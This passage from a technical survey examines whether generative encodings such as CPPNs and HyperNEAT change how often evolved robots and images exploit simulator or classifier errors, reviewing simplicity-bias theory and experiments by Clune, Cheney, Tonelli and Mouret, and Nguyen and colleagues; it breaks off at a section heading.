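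They also tested L-systems by generating every valid system with the starting letter F and a rule of up to nine symbols. They found that 3 per cent of the resulting trees accounted for half of the genomes. They estimated a at 0.13, so 20 extra units of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about six. Complexity scores from different maps are on different scales, so this estimate doesn't mean that L-systems are less biased than other encodings.

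The support is indirect for CPPNs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks with random weights meet the same conditions. CPPNs use different activation functions and usually start with no hidden nodes, so the result may not apply to them.

#### A ceiling is not a bias

The bound limits how probable complex designs can be, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common. Cheney and colleagues' direct voxel genome is an example. As before, suppose a random genome leaves each cell empty with probability 1/2 and fills it with any given material with probability 1/8. A solid slab of 500 voxels, all of one material, then has probability (1/2)⁵⁰⁰ × (1/8)⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and so does the same slab with one particular random arrangement of materials. The encoding appears to meet all five conditions and satisfies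 the bound, but it doesn't favor the uniform slab, whose probability is far below the upper bound.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that designs with probabilities far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these designs can account for only a little of the total probability. The uniform slab fits this pattern under a direct encoding, where the genes for all 500 cells must specify the same material. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish direct from generative encodings. The difference comes from reuse, which lets a random genome produce matching parts without 500 coincidences.

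### When every design is equally fit

Random sampling describes the first generation of a run. Johnston and colleagues asked whether the bias survives evolution. In their model, square tiles with coded edges assemble into flat shapes, and the genome sets the codes. They gave every 16-tile shape the same maximum fitness, so selection did not favour any of the 13,079,255 possible shapes over another. The 17 most symmetric shapes make up about a millionth of the total but about 30 per cent of the shapes the runs settled on.

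Some simulator errors may reward many different designs equally, for example any body that vibrates at a certain frequency. A generative encoding should mostly produce the regular versions, even though irregular ones would score just as well. This supports the claim that the encoding changes the kind of exploit, but it doesn't show that exploits become rarer.

The bias can even outweigh a difference in fitness. Martin and colleagues simulated populations in which two improvements were possible, and the fitter one was harder to reach by mutation. For a range of fitness values, the population first settled on the improvement that mutation produced more often. An irregular exploit might therefore lose to a regular, legitimate gait despite scoring higher. A regular exploit might also prevail over a better legitimate gait that needs an asymmetry.

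Responding to a comment on their paper, Johnston and colleagues agree in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) that asymmetry can be an advantage, as it may be in brains, and add that symmetry is only a special case of simplicity. They also predict that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, because evolution needs time to find rarer variants. If the same holds for exploits, a short run with a generative encoding would show mainly regular exploits, and a longer one would add irregular ones.

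### Newer results on mutation and symmetry

*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a 2026 review, lists an exponential bias toward simple phenotypes as a general property of genotype-phenotype maps. Recent test results are more mixed on how well complexity predicts the effect of a single mutation.

After the first generation, evolution modifies existing designs, so the relevant probability is that of getting from design x to design y in one mutation. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a bound for this case:

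P(x → y) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(y|x) − b)

K̃(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe y once x is known, so it is higher when y is more complex or less similar to x. Researchers used five biological models to test whether mutations from x to y are rarer when K̃(y|x) is higher. In a model of the daily body clock, this held for 99 per cent of the sampled genotypes. In a model of protein folding and a model of self-assembling tiles, it held for only about half. The researchers note that nobody fully understands which systems show a simplicity bias.

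The new bound differs only slightly between regular and irregular exploits. Given a description of a robot with four normal legs, describing one whose legs all twitch requires describing the twitch. If only one leg twitches, the description must also specify which of the four it is, which takes two bits. With a = 1, those two bits lower the bound by a factor of only four. What an encoding needs to produce an exception, such as extra nodes and connections in a graph genome, enters the bound only through its constants, so a prediction about exploits has to use the details of the encoding.

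Agrawal and colleagues' cubes show that symmetry can also be a poor guide to how easy a shape is to encode. Four cubes in a square and four cubes in a row have the same number and type of symmetries, but the square needs one type of cube and the row needs three. Among the seven possible shapes of four cubes, random genomes produce the square most often and the row least often. A quarter-turn of the square moves each cube to the position of the next, so one type can fill all four places. The row's quarter-turn, about its long axis, leaves every cube where it was. Symmetry makes a shape easier to encode only if the building rule can use it, so an exploit that looks regular may still be hard to encode.

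### Four twitching legs

Suppose a simulator rewards a robot whose four legs all twitch at a frequency where the simulation mistakenly adds energy. In any offspring, each relevant gene independently has a 1 per cent chance of mutating to that frequency.

Suppose an exploit requires the same change in all four legs, and each gene has a 0.01 probability of mutating that way. If each leg has its own gene, all four genes have to mutate in the same offspring, which has a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If the legs share one gene, the probability is 0.01. With 100 offspring per generation, the shared gene should produce the exploit in about one generation and the separate genes in about a million. In general, for n parts and a mutation probability p, the probability is pⁿ with separate genes and p with a shared gene, so sharing makes the exploit (1/p)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely.

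#### If each twitching leg pays

The million-fold gap depends on the assumption that three twitching legs score no higher than none. If each twitching leg adds to the score instead, the gap shrinks to about twofold. Under the direct encoding, any of the four legs can start twitching first, which takes about 25 offspring. Selection keeps that robot, and the next three legs take about 33, 50 and 100 offspring. The total is about 208, compared with 100 for the shared gene.

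Martin and colleagues make the same comparison with a monkey typing a phrase of n letters at random on a keyboard with M keys. The monkey has a 1/Mⁿ chance of typing the whole phrase correctly in one attempt, but if each correct letter stays in place, it needs only about n × M keystrokes.

Some cases fall in between. If the exploit starts to raise fitness when two legs twitch, the first pair takes about 1,700 offspring and the other two legs about 150 more, so the shared gene is roughly 18 times faster. If a single twitching leg makes the robot stumble, selection removes the intermediate steps, and the shared gene's speed advantage may be close to its full size.

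#### If the exploit needs one odd leg

Now suppose the exploit works only if the left hind leg twitches and the other three stay steady. The direct encoding finds it with probability 0.01 per offspring. Under the generative encoding, a mutation to the shared gene makes all four legs twitch, so the genome first needs a separate description of the hind leg. If that takes two more mutations, each with probability 0.01, the probability of getting all three mutations in one offspring is 0.01³, or one in a million. The direct encoding is now 10,000 times faster.

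This advantage can also shrink. A second copy of the leg's description doesn't change the robot while the two copies are identical, so it may persist in the population until one of them mutates.

### The honest gait has to evolve too

Reuse also speeds up the evolution of designs that don't exploit the simulator, for the same mathematical reason. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, found that simulated evolution converged faster when they biased mutations toward simplicity. Their targets were mostly binary matrices, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the target is physically valid.

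Suppose a run succeeds as soon as it finds either an exploit, with probability e per offspring, or an honest gait, with probability h. If both probabilities are small, the share of successful runs that end in an exploit is e/(e + h). The table uses the one-step probabilities from above.

| The exploit needs | The honest gait needs | Share of exploits, direct | Share of exploits, generative |
|---|---|---|---|
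| Four matching changes | Four matching changes | 50% | 50% |
| One odd leg | Four matching changes | over 99.99% | about 0.01% |
| Four matching changes | One odd leg | about 0.0001% | about 99.99% |

In the first row, the generative encoding finds the exploit a million times faster, but the exploit's share is the same. The encoding affects that share only when the exploit and the intended solution differ in regularity. Walking straight ahead probably suits matching legs, so a generative encoding has the advantage if the simulator's exploits are irregular. On a task that requires constantly turning to one side, a direct encoding could have the advantage.

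The extreme percentages come from requiring every change to occur at once. If partial versions also raise the score, the percentages become less extreme. In a longer run, a higher-scoring exploit can also replace a winning design that doesn't exploit the simulator.

### Simulator errors that apply to every part

One reason to expect regular exploits is that the simulator uses the same equations for every joint and the same contact rule for every foot. If one leg can exploit an error, the others can too, and repeating the exploit multiplies the benefit.

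Errors in time integration, the calculation that moves a simulation from one moment to the next, fit this argument well. Take a joint that swings like a weight on a spring, with position x, speed v and angular frequency ω. Euler's method, the simplest kind of time integration, computes the values after a time step h as follows:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x² and should stay constant without friction. Substituting the new values gives (1 + ω²h²)(v² + ω²x²), so each step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h². With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and is 2.7 times as large after one second. At twice the frequency, it is about 50 times as large after one second. Many physics engines use more stable methods, but published reports of simulated swimmers that move by twitching suggest that such errors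 do occur.

The formula is the same for every leg, so four identical joints gain four times as much energy as one. A single mutation to a gene shared by all four joints produces the whole gain.

But if each leg gains energy separately, a single twitching leg may already raise fitness. Selection can then build the exploit leg by leg, and as long as mutations are rare, reuse is faster only by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for n parts. That factor is about 2.1 for four parts and 5.2 for a hundred. The argument from uniform errors thus supports a modest advantage for generative encodings. The million-fold advantage requires an error that raises fitness only when several parts use it together.

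The multiplied benefit may still help by making the gain easier for selection to detect. Suppose luck changes a robot's distance by 5 centimetres from one trial to the next, and each twitching leg adds 2 centimetres. Selection will often miss a gain of 2 centimetres, but a gene shared by four legs adds 8 centimetres at once.

The benefits don't always add up, either. Suppose a simulator error pushes each foot away from the centre of the body. If a robot has four identical legs at the corners of a square, the pushes cancel and it stays where it is, whereas a robot with one leg that differs from the others slides across the floor.

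Contact errors also vary from one contact to another, even though the same code handles them all. A simulator may push a foot too hard when the foot sinks into the ground, and a foot that carries more weight sinks deeper. Some engines process contacts one after another, so identical feet can receive slightly different forces. Other errors occur only in particular collisions, such as when two blocks overlap at one corner, and copying a leg doesn't necessarily reproduce the collision.

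### Exploits that need fine tuning

The opposing argument is that many exploits depend on irregular details, and a generative encoding makes such exploits harder to reach. Suppose an exploit requires a specific setting for each of 12 joint angles, with ten possible settings per angle and no pattern among the required ones. A random direct genome has all 12 settings right with probability 10⁻¹². Under either encoding, evolution is very unlikely to find the exploit in one step.

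The direct encoding has the advantage only if partial progress raises the score. It can then adjust one angle at a time without changing the others, which takes about 12 × 10 = 120 random settings. A score that rises gradually therefore speeds up the search for both regular and irregular exploits under a direct encoding. In a generative genome, if one gene sets the same joint in all four legs, a mutation that corrects one leg can spoil the other three. The genome has to create exceptions for individual legs before it can tune them.

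Each irregular exploit may be very improbable, but a simulator might allow enormously many of them. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that 20 cubes can form about 10¹⁴ different shapes, 99.99 per cent of which have no symmetry. Only one has every symmetry of a cube, and about one in 30 of the random genomes that built a 20-cube shape produced it. The combined probability of all the asymmetric shapes was within a factor of about four of the probability of that single shape. If irregular exploits outnumber regular ones to a similar degree, they could remain common under a generative encoding even though any particular one almost never appears.

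### What remains to be measured

No theorem establishes how many regular and irregular exploits a given simulator contains. An experimenter can estimate the numbers by building designs from many random genomes under each encoding, retesting the high scorers with a smaller time step or a better contact model, and recording which ones no longer score well. Random sampling will miss exploits that only appear after long selection, so the experimenter also needs to retest the winners of complete runs.

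It is easier to test whether partial exploits raise the score. If a robot gains distance by twitching all its legs, an experimenter can switch off the twitch in one leg after another and measure how the score falls. A steady decline would mean that a direct encoding could have assembled the exploit almost as quickly as a generative one. If the score collapses as soon as one leg stops, reuse probably mattered a great deal.

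## Controlled comparisons of performance and regularity

Whether a generative encoding lowers the share of exploits depends partly on how quickly it finds regular and irregular solutions compared with a direct encoding. Several experiments have measured this by testing different encodings on the same task. All measured performance, and some also measured regularity, but none counted simulator exploits.

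The most systematic work varied the regularity of the task. In *On The Performance Of Indirect Encoding Across The Continuum Of Regularity* (2011), Clune, Stanley and colleagues compared HyperNEAT with two direct encodings on three tasks and found that HyperNEAT's advantage grew as the tasks became more regular. The figures given here for all three tasks come from Clune's 2010 dissertation, which describes the experiments in detail.

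One of the two direct encodings is FT-NEAT (fixed-topology NEAT), which gives every connection weight its own gene. It keeps NEAT's crossover and division into species, and it builds a network with the same number of neurons as HyperNEAT, so it differs from HyperNEAT almost only in how the genome sets the weights. The other direct encoding is ordinary NEAT, which can also add neurons. Clune used it only for the walking task, because extra neurons wouldn't help with the other two.

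### Matching a list of target weights

In the simplest task, evolution must reproduce a given network with nine inputs and nine outputs, which means matching 81 weights. Clune set some percentage of the target weights to one shared value and chose the rest at random. At 100 per cent, a genome only needs to store one number, while at 0 per cent the target has no pattern.

Fitness doubled each time the total error fell by one unit. Clune tested 11 levels of regularity, with ten runs per level, 1,000 genomes per generation and 1,000 generations per run.

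After 100 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead whenever at least 60 per cent of the weights shared a value. By generation 1,000, FT-NEAT had overtaken it on every version except the two most regular. HyperNEAT still did better when all the weights were the same, and the two algorithms were statistically indistinguishable when 90 per cent were the same.

In the 90 per cent version, about eight of the 81 weights differ from the shared value, and these exceptions limited HyperNEAT. It found the shared value within a few generations but made almost no progress on the exceptions in the hundreds that remained. FT-NEAT performed equally well at every level of regularity, as expected if each gene sets one weight.

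This task suits a direct encoding unusually well, because correcting any single weight always raises the score, whatever the other 80 are doing.

### Connecting each input to one output

In the bit mirroring task, the network has a 7 × 7 grid of inputs, each randomly set to 1 or −1, and a 7 × 7 grid of outputs. Each input has one target output, which should match its value. A correct network has 49 positive connections, with the other 2,352 set to zero. Adding a correct connection may not improve the score, because wrong connections to the same output can still outweigh it.

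In the most regular version, each target is directly opposite its input, and HyperNEAT solved the task perfectly in eight of ten runs. Its scores fell quickly as Clune moved more of the targets to random columns, and then to random rows. They were significantly higher than with random columns only if at least 60 per cent of the targets were still in the matching column, and the threshold was the same for rows. With ten runs per version, smaller benefits could easily have been missed, so the 60 per cent figure is probably not a sharp boundary.

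Even so, FT-NEAT never outperformed HyperNEAT on this grid. HyperNEAT scored significantly higher on every version but one, including the version with completely random targets. Clune attributes this to the regularity that remains when targets are random, since each of the 49 inputs still requires the same pattern of one connection on and all the others off.

A smaller grid repeats that pattern fewer times. In an experiment with random targets and 40 runs per grid size, HyperNEAT's advantage shrank as the grid got smaller and then became a disadvantage, although the trend reversed on the smallest grid, 3 × 3, for reasons Clune could not identify. He also found it hard to invent tasks irregular enough to favour the direct encoding. If that is also true of practical tasks, generative encodings will usually reach high scores sooner, whether or not they do so by exploiting the simulator.

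### Walking with faulty joints

Of the three tasks, only walking uses a physics simulator, so only there could a simulator exploit occur. The robot is the four-legged one whose legs Clune assigned to separate rows of HyperNEAT's grid. Its neural network receives the leg sensor readings, the tilt of the body and a sine wave, and sets a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The network has 800 possible connections. Each robot had six seconds to get as far as possible from its starting point.

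Clune made the task less regular by giving some joints an error. When the network output an angle A for a faulty joint, the joint's target was A + E, where E was between −2.5 and 2.5 degrees and stayed the same for the whole run. He ran each of the three algorithms 50 times with 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 faulty joints, using 150 genomes per generation and 1,000 generations.

HyperNEAT beat both direct encodings, NEAT and FT-NEAT, when no joints or only one joint was faulty. With four faulty joints, it no longer had a significant lead over both. With eight, FT-NEAT was significantly better than HyperNEAT. With all 12 faulty, NEAT was significantly better than HyperNEAT, and FT-NEAT's advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066).

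The errors that reversed the ranking were at most about 1.4 per cent of the hip's 180-degree range of forward swing. HyperNEAT lost its advantage when each joint needed an only slightly different correction. An exploit that depends on fine adjustments to individual joints might similarly favour a direct encoding.

The direct encodings also got worse as more joints became faulty, but less than HyperNEAT did. Clune attributes this partly to the limits on the weights. When a mutation pushes a weight past the limit, the program sets it to the limit, so many weights end up with the same value and the joints they control tend to move alike. FT-NEAT therefore has a slight bias toward matching joints, even though it never reuses a gene.

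#### A rule against vibrating joints

Clune ended a trial early if the joints changed direction more than 960 times in total, because constant vibration breaks real servo motors. The limit allows each of the 12 joints an average of about 13 reversals per second over six seconds, or between six and seven full swings per second.

The rule that cuts trials short makes the robots more realistic, but it also restricts a class of possible exploits before the comparison begins. These results therefore can't show whether one encoding is more prone to high-frequency vibration. The number of trials cut short would be informative, particularly if broken down by encoding and generation.

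### How much regularity came from the encoding

Clune watched videos of the best robot from each of the 50 runs without faulty joints. He judged all of the HyperNEAT gaits to be regular, with coordinated legs that repeated the same movement, but only a few of the FT-NEAT and NEAT gaits to be regular. In most of the others, some legs flailed or tripped the robot, and the robot often cartwheeled before falling over. Plots of the joint angles were consistent with these impressions.

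He also measured the regularity of the networks by compressing their weight files with gzip. This saved an average of 4,488 bytes on the HyperNEAT files and 3,349 bytes on the FT-NEAT files, a significant difference. The measure is rough, because the number of bytes saved also depends on the length of the original file. It is also conservative in one respect, since gzip detects repeated symbols but misses patterns such as weights that increase by a constant amount.

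Two observations suggest that much of this regularity came from the encoding, although selection could also have produced it, because coordinated legs help a robot travel. First, some of the random HyperNEAT robots in the first generation already coordinated their legs, before any selection. Second, the output grid contained two columns of neurons that controlled nothing, so a regular pattern in their connections gave a robot no advantage. In nearly every HyperNEAT network, the pattern from the working columns still continued into the unused ones.

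But regular behaviour doesn't require regular wiring. The best FT-NEAT run produced a fairly regular gait with a network that Clune found hard to distinguish from one with random weights. A study that relates exploits to regularity would therefore need to specify whether it measures the regularity of the structure the genome encodes or of the resulting movement.

#### Scrambling the layout

To test how much HyperNEAT depends on the layout of the neurons, Clune ran 50 trials, each with a different random arrangement of the inputs and outputs. The robots travelled less far on average than with the layout he had designed, but HyperNEAT still significantly outperformed FT-NEAT.

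In theory, a random layout could contain too much information for the usual bias toward simple designs to hold. HyperNEAT keeps some advantage with such a layout, whether or not the bias holds. Clune suggests that it may still benefit from reusing weights, or from useful geometric relationships that arise in the layout by chance.

#### Large changes from one mutation

Reuse also changes the effect of a mutation. For each algorithm, Clune compared more than a million offspring produced by mutation alone with their parents. With HyperNEAT, 5.8 per cent of offspring had more than 20 times their parent's fitness, compared with 0.35 per cent for FT-NEAT and 0.21 per cent for NEAT. HyperNEAT also produced more extreme losses in fitness.

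Because fitness was 2 raised to the square of the distance, a robot had to increase its distance only from 2 units to 2.9 for a twentyfold gain in fitness. Some of the gains were probably recoveries, in which one mutation immobilized a good robot and the next restored it. Still, the figures fit the argument that reuse speeds up coordinated changes, in regular simulator exploits as well as in legitimate gaits.

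#### After the time limit

Clune removed the six-second limit and measured how long the best robots kept moving before they fell. On average, only the HyperNEAT robots lasted longer than the six seconds they had been selected for, and they lasted significantly longer than the robots from either direct encoding.

This is the closest the walking experiment comes to checking whether a high score reflects the intended behaviour. A robot can score well without learning to walk if it lunges forward and falls just after the trial ends. But a real robot could do the same, so this is evidence about loopholes in the fitness function. A longer trial in the same simulator would not address any errors in the simulated physics.

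### Adding direct refinement to a regular solution

HybrID runs HyperNEAT first, then switches to a direct encoding in which every weight has its own gene. Comparing it with HyperNEAT alone tests whether HyperNEAT's difficulty with exceptions limits its performance. In the walking experiment, Clune switched encodings at generation 500 of 1,000 and ran each version 50 times. The table shows HybrID's improvement over HyperNEAT alone.

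| Faulty joints | Improvement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | No |
| 1 | 10% | No |
| 4 | 27% | Yes |
| 8 | 64% | Yes |
| 12 | 44% | Yes |

HybrID also outperformed both direct encodings on every version of the tasks, including those where the direct encodings had beaten HyperNEAT. The regular solution from its first 500 generations was a better starting point than a direct encoding could produce alone.

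Switching encodings also lowered the mutation rate per gene from 0.08 to 0.0008. Clune tested whether the lower rate could explain the improvement by reducing HyperNEAT's own rate to 0.0008 at the same point, and found no significant benefit on any of the three tasks.

HyperNEAT's overall pattern remained after the direct phase in every run, and in many runs only a few weights visibly changed. In one example, the only noticeable change was a single strong connection. HyperNEAT can make exceptions to a pattern for a row, a column or a neuron, but Clune rarely saw it make one for a single connection.

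One would look for irregular exploits among those few irregular changes. An experimenter could retest the best robots from generations 500 and 1,000 in a more accurate simulator. If the robots keep most of the distance gained by generation 500 but lose the later gains, the direct phase has probably tuned them to errors in the simulator. The experiment would also need a control group that continues with HyperNEAT, since later generations might contain more exploits under any encoding.

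#### Choosing when to switch

In the original HybrID, the experimenter chooses the switching point in advance. Helms and Clune tested two alternatives in 2017. One of them, Auto-Switch-HybrID, changes encodings when the best fitness has risen by less than 0.5 per cent over 100 generations. It averages the best fitness over five generations at each end of that interval so that one unusually fit robot doesn't delay the switch.

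Offset-HybrID never switches. Each genome contains a CPPN and a separate list of offsets, one per connection, and the builder adds the two:

weight = CPPN output + offset

All the offsets start at zero, so the network begins as an ordinary HyperNEAT network and acquires exceptions gradually. Each alternative outperformed the original HybrID, but on different types of problem.

Offset-HybrID would be particularly convenient for studying exploits, because its genome stores the regular and irregular parts of a solution separately. An experimenter could set an evolved robot's offsets to zero to measure how much of its score depended on them, then repeat the test in a more accurate physics simulator.

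### Soft robots from a formula or a list

In 2013, Cheney and colleagues compared the encodings by evolving the bodies of soft robots instead of neural networks. They ran the CPPN encoding and the direct voxel encoding 35 times each, with 30 robots per generation and 1,000 generations per run. A robot's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved over ten cycles of muscle activity.

The CPPN robots travelled much farther than the directly encoded ones. They improved rapidly early in a run, while evolution produced different ways of moving, and then more slowly as it refined one of them. The directly encoded robots barely improved, and even at the end of a run they looked much like the random robots from the start.

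The difference in regularity was just as clear, although Cheney and colleagues judged it by eye. The CPPN robots had large patches of a single material, while the directly encoded robots looked like random mixtures.

The size of the effect is weaker evidence about encodings in general than it may appear. Each run tested about 30,000 robots, only six for each of the direct genome's 5,000 genes. A larger population or a longer run might have helped the direct encoding more than the CPPN. The two encodings also used different search algorithms, so a direct voxel genome evolved with NEAT's rules for species and crossover would be a better control.

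Cheney and colleagues also kept the CPPN encoding but changed the fitness function, penalizing the number of voxels, the amount of muscle or the number of connections between voxels in separate treatments. Distances travelled stayed broadly similar, but the ways of moving changed. Three of the six common types, including one that jittered along by bouncing its rear, never evolved without a penalty. Because the fitness function can change the behaviour an encoding produces, a comparison of exploits between two encodings must use the same fitness function for both.

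### Regular networks that aren't modular

Clune tested whether HyperNEAT, which readily produces symmetry and repetition, also produces modules. The test used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each side can show 16 patterns, half of which count as objects. In one version, the network has to report whether both sides show an object, and in another, whether either side does. An engineer would process the two sides separately and then combine the answers.

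HyperNEAT did poorly. A network that keeps the two sides separate needs at most 69 of the 121 possible connections (57 per cent), but the best HyperNEAT networks typically used about 95 per cent, and many used all of them. When Clune manually removed the connections between the two sides, performance improved on nearly every version of the task, so a modular network would have scored better if evolution had found one.

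He also tried to encourage modules indirectly. Raising the threshold below which HyperNEAT drops a connection produced sparser networks but not better ones, which suggests HyperNEAT was dropping the wrong connections. Placing the two sides farther apart in the layout didn't help either. On a much simpler task, where the network only had to add up the inputs on each side, 19 of 20 runs removed every connection between the sides. HyperNEAT can therefore produce modules, but it struggled to do so on the harder task.

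Like the generative encoding, the direct encoding FT-NEAT performed poorly on the full task, even though an earlier study by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had evolved modular networks for that task with a different direct encoding. Clune could not say which difference between the experiments was responsible.

The retina task also has a fitness loophole. When the network has to detect an object on both sides, the correct answer is "no" for 192 of the 256 possible images, so a network that always answers "no" scores 75 per cent. Clune thinks HyperNEAT probably started from this shortcut and then added some information about particular images. FT-NEAT's results followed the same general pattern, so neither encoding obviously protects against this loophole.

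#### A separate output for each connection

Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, traced the problem to HyperNEAT's use of a single CPPN output to determine both whether a connection exists and how strong it is. To remove some connections, evolution has to push that output toward zero in part of the network, which can distort the pattern of weights elsewhere.

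The CPPN had a second output, the link expression output. The builder created a connection only if this output was greater than zero, and took the connection's weight from the original output. In some treatments, evolution also started with CPPNs that favoured connections between nearby neurons. These CPPNs contained a Gaussian of the difference between two neurons' positions, like the CPPN in the three-sensor example.

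They ran each treatment 100 times for 5,000 generations on a version of the retina task that requires a separate answer for each side.

| How HyperNEAT chose which connections to create | Runs with a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| Low fixed threshold | 2% |
| High fixed threshold | 12% |
| Fixed threshold, weights initially biased toward nearby neurons | 0% |
| Threshold that rises with distance | 0% |
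| Separate output, no initial bias | 12% |
| Separate output, initial bias toward nearby neurons in all directions | 67% |
| Separate output, initial bias toward nearby neurons from left to right | 91% |

On its own, the second output did no better than a high threshold. Combining it with an initial preference for short connections produced the large improvement, and the most successful preference matched the left-right division of the task. With that preference, 85 per cent of runs ended with no connections between the two sides.

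The experimenters knew where the modules should be and strongly biased evolution toward that arrangement. The encoding therefore supplied part of the specification, and the same seed might be useless on a task that divides differently. This also means that an experiment with standard HyperNEAT tests how regularity affects exploits but provides little evidence about modularity. A modular controller might make it easier for one leg to behave abnormally without disturbing the other three, which could affect exploits quite differently.

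### Networks with the same score

In most of these experiments, the encodings reached very different scores. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) compared networks that had all reached the same score.

Tonelli and Mouret evolved neural networks that could learn which lever to press when a particular light came on, in a simulation of the cage used to teach animals this task. With four lights and four levers, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of rules. During evolution, a network had to learn between one and seven of these sets. Afterwards, Tonelli and Mouret tested the best network from each run on all 256, but analysed only those with a perfect score on the sets used in evolution.

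One study compared a direct encoding, a simplified HyperNEAT and a map-based encoding, which builds groups of identical neurons and treats every neuron in a group the same way. The same search algorithm evolved all three. Each combination of encoding and number of rule sets had 30 runs, for a total of 630.

The map-based networks learned the most new rule sets, and the direct networks learned the fewest. The direct encoding needed at least six rule sets during evolution to match what the map-based encoding achieved with two. Every network had a perfect score in evolution, so the differences can't be due to one encoding being better at reaching that score.

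The encodings ranked in the same order on regularity. Tonelli and Mouret counted a network as regular if they could swap two groups of neurons without changing its structure. All the map-based networks were regular, as were 80 to 100 per cent of the simplified HyperNEAT networks. For the direct encoding, the share rose from 20 per cent when the fitness function used one rule set to 60 to 70 per cent when it used six or more, so a more demanding fitness function produced regularity even without an encoding biased toward it.

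Across the experiment, more regular networks tended to learn better, whichever encoding produced them. But one directly encoded network with little symmetry learned 99 per cent of the rule sets, while a regular network from the simplified HyperNEAT learned only 70 per cent.

This resembles the question about exploits, since some perfect scores held up on a broader test and others didn't. If the full list of 256 sets counts as the more accurate test, a network's score on it is its retained fitness. The cause of the loss is different, however, because these networks had specialized in a small number of correct test cases, while a simulator exploit depends on an incorrect one. Regularity does not prevent such an exploit if the same error applies to every leg.

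### Why exploit rates need equal fitness

If someone retested the 35 directly encoded soft robots in a more accurate simulator and found no exploits, this would be weak evidence that direct encodings avoid exploits. A search too weak to find a good way of moving may also be too weak to find an exploit.

A stronger search has the opposite problem. As scores approach the limit of what a robot can do in correct physics, further gains have to come from the simulator's errors. Say the limit for some task is 10 metres, and two encodings are equally prone to exploits at any given score. In 100 runs each, the best designs might look like this:

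| Distance in the simulator | Share that are exploits, either encoding | Direct runs | Generative runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 5% | 80 | 20 |
| 5 to 10 metres | 20% | 20 | 60 |
| Over 10 metres | 100% | 0 | 20 |

The generative encoding produces about four times as many exploits as the direct encoding (33 versus 8), but the entire difference comes from how far the robots travelled. The totals alone therefore do not show that generative encodings are more prone to exploits.

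To avoid this, the experimenter can choose several distances in advance, say 3, 5 and 7 metres, and save the first design in each run to pass each one. All the saved designs then go through the same retest, and the experimenter compares those that passed the same distance. The results should also include the number of runs that reached each distance, because an encoding whose designs rarely reach 7 metres may leave too few to compare. Tonelli and Mouret had this problem on four rule sets, where too few of the simplified HyperNEAT networks scored perfectly to allow a statistical test.

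Two encodings can reach the same fitness after testing different numbers of designs. If the direct encoding takes ten times as many generations to reach 7 metres, the search has also had ten times as many chances to find an exploit. That is a disadvantage of the direct encoding, but it isn't the same as a bias toward exploits. Reporting the number of designs tested before each distance is reached would help to separate the effect of a longer search from such a bias.

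Selecting designs by fitness also selects them by regularity. In Clune's walking experiment, the typical directly encoded gait was irregular, but the best ones were mostly regular. With a high fitness threshold, the experiment would therefore compare ordinary HyperNEAT robots with the directly encoded robots most like them, and the two groups might have similar exploit rates only because their designs were similar. The experimenter should measure the regularity of each saved design and check whether irregular designs lose more of their score than regular ones with the same encoding and fitness.

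## Comparisons in which the evaluator itself is flawed

None of the comparisons so far checked high scores against an evaluator with fewer errors. Image classifiers make that check easy, because if a classifier labels an image "starfish" with near certainty, anyone can look and see whether it is right. An experimenter can therefore evolve images with two encodings against the same flawed classifier and compare the errors that each search finds.

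### Evolving images for a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used two neural networks as evaluators. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, was trained on the 60,000 training images in MNIST. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet. Each network gives an image one confidence score per class, and the scores add up to 100 per cent. An image's fitness for a class was its confidence score for that class.

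Both encodings used the search algorithm MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it copies a random image from the archive, mutates the copy and scores it on every class. The copy replaces the stored image for any class on which it scores higher, so a mutated copy of a low-scoring lizard image may become the best bagel image.

The direct encoding stores every pixel separately. A digit image takes 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, and a colour image takes three numbers for each of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608. Every run started from random noise.

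The generative encoding is a CPPN that takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and returns its brightness or colour. Nguyen and colleagues knew that this encoding could produce images that both people and AlexNet recognised, because users of PicBreeder had already bred some. On that website, people choose the images they like as parents for the next generation. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get more of these recognisable images.

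| Dataset | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Most of the high-scoring images looked nothing like their labels. On MNIST, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the classifier labelled as each digit with 99.99 per cent confidence, and the CPPN encoding took only a few. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached 99 per cent confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The CPPN images scored about as high as real photographs. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives a median of 86.7 per cent for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly.

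Both encodings produced images that fooled the networks. The directly encoded images look like television static, while the CPPN images have clean lines and repeated shapes. Many of the CPPN images also contain a feature of the target object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, a grid of buttons for a remote control, or orange on blue for a starfish.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the repetition raised the score or was only a by-product of the encoding. When they erased some of the repeated shapes by hand, the classifier's confidence fell slightly in many images. The extra copies in those images had therefore raised the score a little, as the extra twitching legs did in the theoretical example.

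### More trials for the direct encoding

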